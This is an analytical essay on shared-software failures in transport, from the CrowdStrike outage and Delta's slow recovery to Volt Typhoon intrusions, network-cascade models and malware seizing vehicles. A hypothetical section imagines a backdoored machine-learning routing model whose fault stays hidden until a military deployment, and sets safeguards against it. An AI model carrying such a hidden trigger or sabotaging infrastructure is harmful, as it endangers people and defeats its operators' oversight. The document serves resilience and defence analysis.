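CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches a computer for signs of an attack, and the company updates it by sending files of search patterns. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of file introduced that February. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm at first because the early files had a wildcard in field 21, which matches anything, so Falcon never tried to read a 21st value.

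The 19 July file had a real search pattern in that field. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read memory past the end of its list and crashed. Part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed too.

CrowdStrike had tested the file type in several ways, but its test files used the wildcard too. A separate program that checked each file before release wrongly assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values. The company also sent the file out without a staged release. It now uses staged releases and lets customers choose when to install such files.

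The faulty file contained search patterns written by CrowdStrike's engineers, not a learned model. Falcon does contain learned models, but CrowdStrike describes the search patterns as separate from them. A supplier could make the same mistake with a learned model by sending an inadequately tested version to every customer at once.

Microsoft estimated that under 1% of all Windows devices were affected (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, 2024). The damage was so large because of who used those computers.

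### Why some airlines recovered later

Airlines cancelled about 6,855 flights worldwide that day, or 6% of the schedule, according to the analytics company Cirium in Aviation News. Business Travel News' *Severe Technical Issue Disrupts Flights Globally* gives Cirium's count up to 6 p.m. Eastern time as 5,582.

The large US airlines all stopped flying for a while, then recovered at very different speeds, as Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder* describes.

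| Airline | Time to recover | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| American | Mostly by that evening | 51 main-fleet flights the next day |
| United | Three days | More than 1,400 in total |
| Delta | Five days | About 7,000 in total |

Delta said that 60% of its most important applications ran on Windows, including the backups, and that staff had to reset 40,000 servers in person. But its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said the greatest delay came from losing a program that tracks flight crews. An airline can't send out an aircraft without a rested crew in the right city, so Delta could not rebuild its schedule until it knew where its crews were.

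Another company serviced the crew-tracking program, and Delta said the disruption had flooded it with incomplete data. If that is right, Delta had two kinds of failure in succession. First, its computers crashed together because they ran the same CrowdStrike software (a common-cause failure). The disruption then overwhelmed the crew-tracking program (a cascading failure). Fixing the computers ended the common-cause failure but left thousands of crew members in the wrong places.

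Microsoft blamed Delta for not modernising its systems, but that can't be the whole explanation, because an airline consultant told Travel Weekly that crew-tracking systems are among the oldest software at established airlines generally. Bad luck probably mattered too. The outage hit on the busiest travel weekend of the summer, when Delta's flights were more than 90% full, leaving few seats for stranded passengers (Fortune, 2024). OAG's *CrowdStrike Travel Chaos* (2024) suggests weather may have added to the cancellations in Atlanta, Delta's main hub. The US Department of Transportation has closed its inquiry, but Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike continues, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta*.

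Southwest and Alaska did not use CrowdStrike and cancelled relatively few flights. China's major airlines also stayed close to their normal levels.

### How far armed forces depend on civilian transport

Armies use many of the same railways, ports and airports as civilians. General Randall Reed, whose US Transportation Command has to move American combat power, told the US Senate that over 85% of it is in the continental United States (*Statement of General Randall Reed*, 2026). In a large, rapid mobilisation, civilian railways, ports and airports would handle most of the troops and equipment, according to *Military Mobility Depends on Secure Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank FDD.

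Reed testified that commercial ships carry more than 90% of the supplies that sustain a force after the first surge, and that about 40% of the command's everyday flying is commercial, as reported in *Pentagon Chiefs Detail Global Military Deployments, Stress Allied Support* (2026).

The army depends on railways in a similar way, but with weaker guarantees of access. According to planning figures in *Rail Assured Movement* (Stover, 2021), a heavy brigade, which has tanks, needs 235 ordinary railcars and 59 heavy ones that the Pentagon owns. The Pentagon owned 1,897 railcars in total in 2019, but its planners expected to need several thousand in the first 30 days of a surge. It has agreements that guarantee access to civilian aircraft and ships in an emergency, but Stover found none for railcars and locomotives, and Reed's statement mentions none.

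Roads cannot always replace railways for moving heavy equipment. In 2022 Germany refused to let French tanks bound for Romania travel by road, so officials had to charter trains, Energy Daily reported.

This gives an enemy a reason to attack civilian transport. The Cipher Brief (2026) argues that China might gain an advantage just by delaying American forces in rail yards and ports, without having to destroy them.

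### The Volt Typhoon intrusions

Chinese state hackers have already entered some of the networks involved. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners published *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, which confirms that a group called Volt Typhoon broke into organisations in communications, energy, transport and water. The group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years.

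The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis. They inferred this intent partly because the hackers repeatedly stole passwords and studied the networks but showed little interest in the information that spies usually want. Most of the intrusions were in office networks, but in one confirmed case the hackers reached a system that controls equipment and could have moved to another. The advisory reports no case in which they used this access to stop a train or close a port.

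Published accounts disagree about how the group works. Lee and Bentley (2026) write in *The End of Strategic Sanctuary*, a US Army journal article, that it placed malicious code in the computers of American ports. CISA found that the group rarely used malware once it was inside and relied on stolen passwords and the administration tools already on the computers. CISA's account deserves more weight because it draws on investigations of the affected networks. The difference matters for defence because a program that scans for malicious code can easily miss an intruder who logs in as an administrator and changes a setting.

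### A hypothetical deployment

In this hypothetical scenario, three heavy brigades have orders to travel by rail from three bases to three ports. The railway, the ports and the army's transport command all use the same machine-learning model to assign trains to routes and predict their arrival times. Someone then corrupts an update to the model.

| Step | Closest real case | Assumption needed | Safeguard |
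|---|---|---|---|
| The corrupted update reaches every user | Malicious versions of LiteLLM; the CrowdStrike update | All three organisations install it at about the same time | Staged release, because a signature check would not stop an attacker who had the supplier's key |
| The fault stays hidden until a large military movement begins | The locks in the Polish trains; backdoors in the TrojAI experiments | Routine tests contain no such movement | Rehearsing a full deployment with the software actually in use |
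| The model sends every train to one port | None | Dispatchers accept the routes | A fixed limit on trains per port, in separate software |
| The port fills and trains wait on the main line | Waymo's overloaded queue in San Francisco | Arrivals exceed unloading capacity for more than a day | Holding trains at their bases; using another port |
| Staff switch to manual work | Delta's recovery | Manual dispatching is much slower | Printed movement records and regular practice |
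| Commanders act on wrong arrival times | The outdated record in Minab; the false report about the Chinese ship | The screen shows predicted arrivals as if they had happened | People at the port count the railcars and report by a separate route |

The scenario's assumption of a single shared model is doubtful. In 2025, ten trains carried 1,265 pieces of Florida National Guard equipment from Georgia to California, according to Trains' *CSX and BNSF team up on Florida National Guard's biggest rail deployment* (2025). Staff at the railway company CSX had to translate the Army's shipping documents into a form the company's computers could use. Separate systems are inefficient, but they make it harder for one corrupted update to reach everyone.

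The separation may be shrinking. Reed says Transportation Command uses AI to predict transport demand and manage capacity. It also plans to finish building a single transport management system for more than 100,000 users by the 2030 fiscal year. Reed doesn't say that AI will route freight trains. The German plans are closer to the scenario because they would let a learned model control trains in Stuttgart from 2029, but they concern a city railway.

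Misrouting every train would also be relatively easy to catch. Port staff would notice tanks arriving with no ship to carry them, and railway dispatchers know roughly where military trains normally go. A model that predicted arrivals a day too early, or sent vehicles ahead of their ammunition, would be harder to catch. The estimate below assumes that every train is misrouted because that is easier to calculate.

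Lee and Bentley give planners a scenario without AI, in which a port loses power 48 hours before a brigade is due to load, while a false story on social media brings 200 protesters to its gates. They consider a full attack on the homeland the least likely case and expect partial disruptions instead. The corrupted model would be one such disruption.

### How long the delay would be

Stover's figures give 294 railcars for each heavy brigade, or 882 for three. An archived page about a military rail terminal, *2012 Rail Project Results*, lists a required capacity of 112 railcars a day. Suppose that every base loads and every port unloads at this rate, and that travel time is the same on every route and so can be left out.

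Each brigade to its own port: 294 ÷ 112 = 2.6 days

All three brigades to one port: 882 ÷ 112 = 7.9 days

The worst delay is therefore about 5.3 days, but the port's yard fills much sooner. Each day 336 railcars arrive and 112 leave, so the number waiting grows by 224. A yard with room for 300 would be full after 32 hours, and further trains would have to wait on the main line, where they would block civilian freight.

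If staff notice the error after *D* days and immediately restore the previous version of the model, the trains that have not yet left go to the right ports. The equipment already at the wrong port has to leave from there. Then

Delay = 2 × D

Each hour of misrouting thus costs two hours. If staff instead dispatch the remaining trains by hand at half the normal speed, then

Delay = 2 × D or 2.6 − D, whichever is larger

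| Staff notice the error after | Delay if they restore the old version | Delay if they work by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.5 days | 2.4 days |
| 12 hours | 1 day | 2.1 days |
| 24 hours | 2 days | 2 days |
| 48 hours | 4 days | 4 days |
| Never | 5.3 days | 5.3 days |

When staff notice the error early, slow manual work causes more delay than the misrouting. An army therefore needs a tested way to restore the old version of the system, as well as people who can work without the system. The old version must be free of the attacker's changes.

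The calculation leaves out some likely problems. Trains stuck on the main line would delay the ones behind them, and ships waiting at the other two ports would have to sail to the crowded one. It also leaves out any cranes and workers the port could borrow from elsewhere, which would shorten the delay.

Ports can be crowded even when the software works. *Contested logistics* (Chung, Sardak and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 bases from which the United States would send its main ground forces overseas. Six of them, including Fort Hood and Fort Bliss, use the port of Corpus Christi in Texas. Transportation Command rehearses diverting large deployments to alternate ports, which would help if a schedule were corrupted as well as if a port were damaged.

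A delay of 5.3 days would be serious, since Stover cites a Pentagon objective of getting forces to a distant theatre within ten days. But if the army had to deploy without notice, Stover expects it would wait about 12 days for railcars to finish their commercial deliveries and reach the base. An agreement that guaranteed railcars might therefore save more time than perfect software security. The army would still need secure software as well, because an attacker could wait to strike until the railcars had arrived.

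A late train is usually dangerous only when commanders don't know that it is late. If the screen wrongly shows that an air defence battery has reached the port, they might send troops forward on the next ship and expect the battery to follow within hours. The troops could then face missile attacks for days without protection. Discovery of the sabotage could also escalate a crisis, as a false alarm can. Both the unprotected deployment and the escalation are conjecture.

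### Common-cause failure

Backup computers protect a deployment only if they don't fail for the same reason as the main one. Suppose that each scheduling computer has a probability *p* of failing during the deployment, and that a share *β* of these failures comes from a cause that stops all the computers at once. With *n* computers,

Chance that all of them fail = β × p + [(1 − β) × p]^n

The first part is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that every computer fails independently. The table assumes *p* is 1%.

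| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that both of two computers fail | Chance that all three of three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If the computers fail independently, adding a third makes a total failure 100 times less likely. If one failure in ten has a common cause (*β* = 10%), the third computer reduces the risk by only about 7%. For the CrowdStrike fault, *β* was close to 100% among computers that had received the file, so a backup running the same software was of little use.

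The obvious remedy is to run different software on each computer, but an attacker then has three programs in which to find a weakness, and staff have three to maintain. If each program has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 3%. Different programs are still the better choice for a deployment that can lose one port but not all of them. A system that needs every part to work, such as a single railway line with three signalling zones, does not benefit.

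Nobody has published a value of *β* for railways and ports that use AI. A value estimated from past accidents would probably be too low for an attack, because an attacker who wants to stop all the computers will look for something they share.

### When two networks depend on each other

The formula for common-cause failure does not cover a failure that moves back and forth between two systems. The physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues circulated the best-known model of that process in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009) and published it in 2010.

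Suppose one network consists of railway junctions and the other of control computers. Each junction needs one particular computer, and that computer needs power from the same junction. When some junctions fail, their computers stop. This cuts other computers off from the largest connected group in their network, and in the model any node cut off in this way also stops working. The junctions that depend on those computers then fail, and the process repeats until no more nodes are lost.

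Let *p* now be the share of junctions that survive the first failure, and let *S* be the share of all junctions still working at the end. In a random network with an average of four links per node, e^(−4S) is the chance that none of a node's links leads to the largest group (e is about 2.718). This gives

One network alone: S = p × (1 − e^(−4S))

Two fully dependent networks: S = p × (1 − e^(−4S))²

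The square appears because a junction must now belong to its own network's largest group, and its computer must belong to the other network's largest group. A single network keeps a large connected group if more than 1/4, or 25%, of its nodes survive the first failure. For the dependent pair, that share must exceed 2.455/4, or about 61%.

| Junctions that survive the first failure | Still working, one network | Still working, two dependent networks |
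|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

The two columns are almost the same at 90%, so a small failure would give operators little warning of the danger. Between 62% and 60%, the dependent pair collapses while the single network hardly changes. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes this abrupt collapse as a general feature of interdependent networks.

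The preprint also reports that a network with a few highly connected nodes and many poorly connected ones withstands random failures better than a more even network when it stands alone, but worse when it depends on another network. A well-connected junction can fail because the computer it depends on is poorly connected. This is a concern for transport, where a few large hubs handle much of the traffic.

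The model is still a poor guide to when a real railway would collapse. Real dependence is usually partial. For example, a port may have its own generator, and a dispatcher can direct trains by telephone. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) also covers partial dependence. As fewer nodes depend on the other network, the critical share falls back towards 25%, and if the dependence is weak enough, the collapse becomes gradual. Nodes cut off from the largest group may also keep working, just as a port with no connection to the national railway can still load the tanks already in its yard.

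The model also leaves out repair, so a failed node never comes back. Delta lost control of its schedule, but it recovered within a week because staff could restart servers and find crews.

Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. It counts a junction as working if it is connected, however long trains take to get through. Chung and colleagues therefore used a measure that includes delay. A route that takes twice as long as usual scores 50%, and a broken one scores zero. When they removed 10% of the track in the US military's strategic rail network, the average score fell to about 30%, so a network can lose most of its usefulness while many routes still exist. Highways scored about 65–70% after a similar loss. These figures still leave out traffic jams, because the researchers calculated travel times from fixed speeds.

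Most of these simplifications would matter less in a short war. A five-day repair is quick for an airline but could be too slow for an army that has to arrive within ten days.

### Malware that turns vehicles and robots on people

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, includes scenarios much worse than a late brigade, in which malware takes over vehicles and military robots and turns them on people. The paper argues more broadly that AI could cause a global catastrophe well before it can improve itself. The table shows what such a malware attack would require.

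| Requirement | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The malware reaches many kinds of machine at once | One update can reach a whole robotaxi fleet, and many companies build on the same software packages | Manufacturers use different software, and armies keep many weapons off public networks |
| It can steer vehicles or fire weapons | Researchers took partial control of a Jeep over the mobile network in 2015 | Most cars have a driver who can brake, and most weapons in storage are not loaded |
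| The machines can find people | Driverless cars already detect pedestrians, and Russia's V2U drone can select targets | An attacker would have to adapt the malware to each system |
| Nobody can stop them in time | Clearing the stopped cars in Wuhan took hours | Vehicles crash, get stuck and run out of fuel, and drones run out of ammunition |

The Jeep experiment is the strongest evidence about cars. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek cut the engine's power on a highway and disabled the brakes at low speed, but they could control the steering only in reverse. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The experiment showed that a car can be controlled remotely, but Miller and Valasek had spent a long time studying that model.

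Variety between manufacturers is the best protection, because an attacker then has to find a separate flaw in each make. If an attacker had a 10% chance of taking over each of five unrelated makes of car, the chance of taking over all five would be 1 in 100,000. If all five used the same vulnerable component, the chance could be as high as 10%. AI that finds flaws quickly weakens this protection, because an attacker could search all five systems at once. Turchin and Denkenberger's scenario is therefore more plausible now than when they described it, though the attacker would still have to turn each flaw into control of a moving vehicle.

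The number of machines also limits the harm. Waymo's recall in 2026 covered 3,871 vehicles. If an attacker took over every one and each killed one person before it crashed or somebody stopped it, about 3,900 people would die. That is roughly a tenth of the number who die on US roads each year, and far short of a global catastrophe. To kill millions, the attacker would need to control millions of vehicles, or weapons that each kill far more people than a car can. There is no evidence that anyone has such control.

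Military robots could become the greater danger as armies buy more of them. A drone that selects its own targets already carries sensors and explosives, so an attacker might only have to change what it classifies as an enemy. Malware infected the drone ground stations at Creech Air Force Base, though the Air Force said it did not reach the flight controls. On this evidence, it is conceivable that an attacker could turn one type of drone against its own army's soldiers, but turning every army's machines would require separate successes against rival states that deliberately keep their weapons software apart.

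An attacker who could reach millions of vehicles would find it much easier to stop them than to aim them at people, because stopping them doesn't require steering or chasing pedestrians. If vehicles stopped across a whole country, ambulances, food deliveries and military convoys would all be stuck on the same roads.
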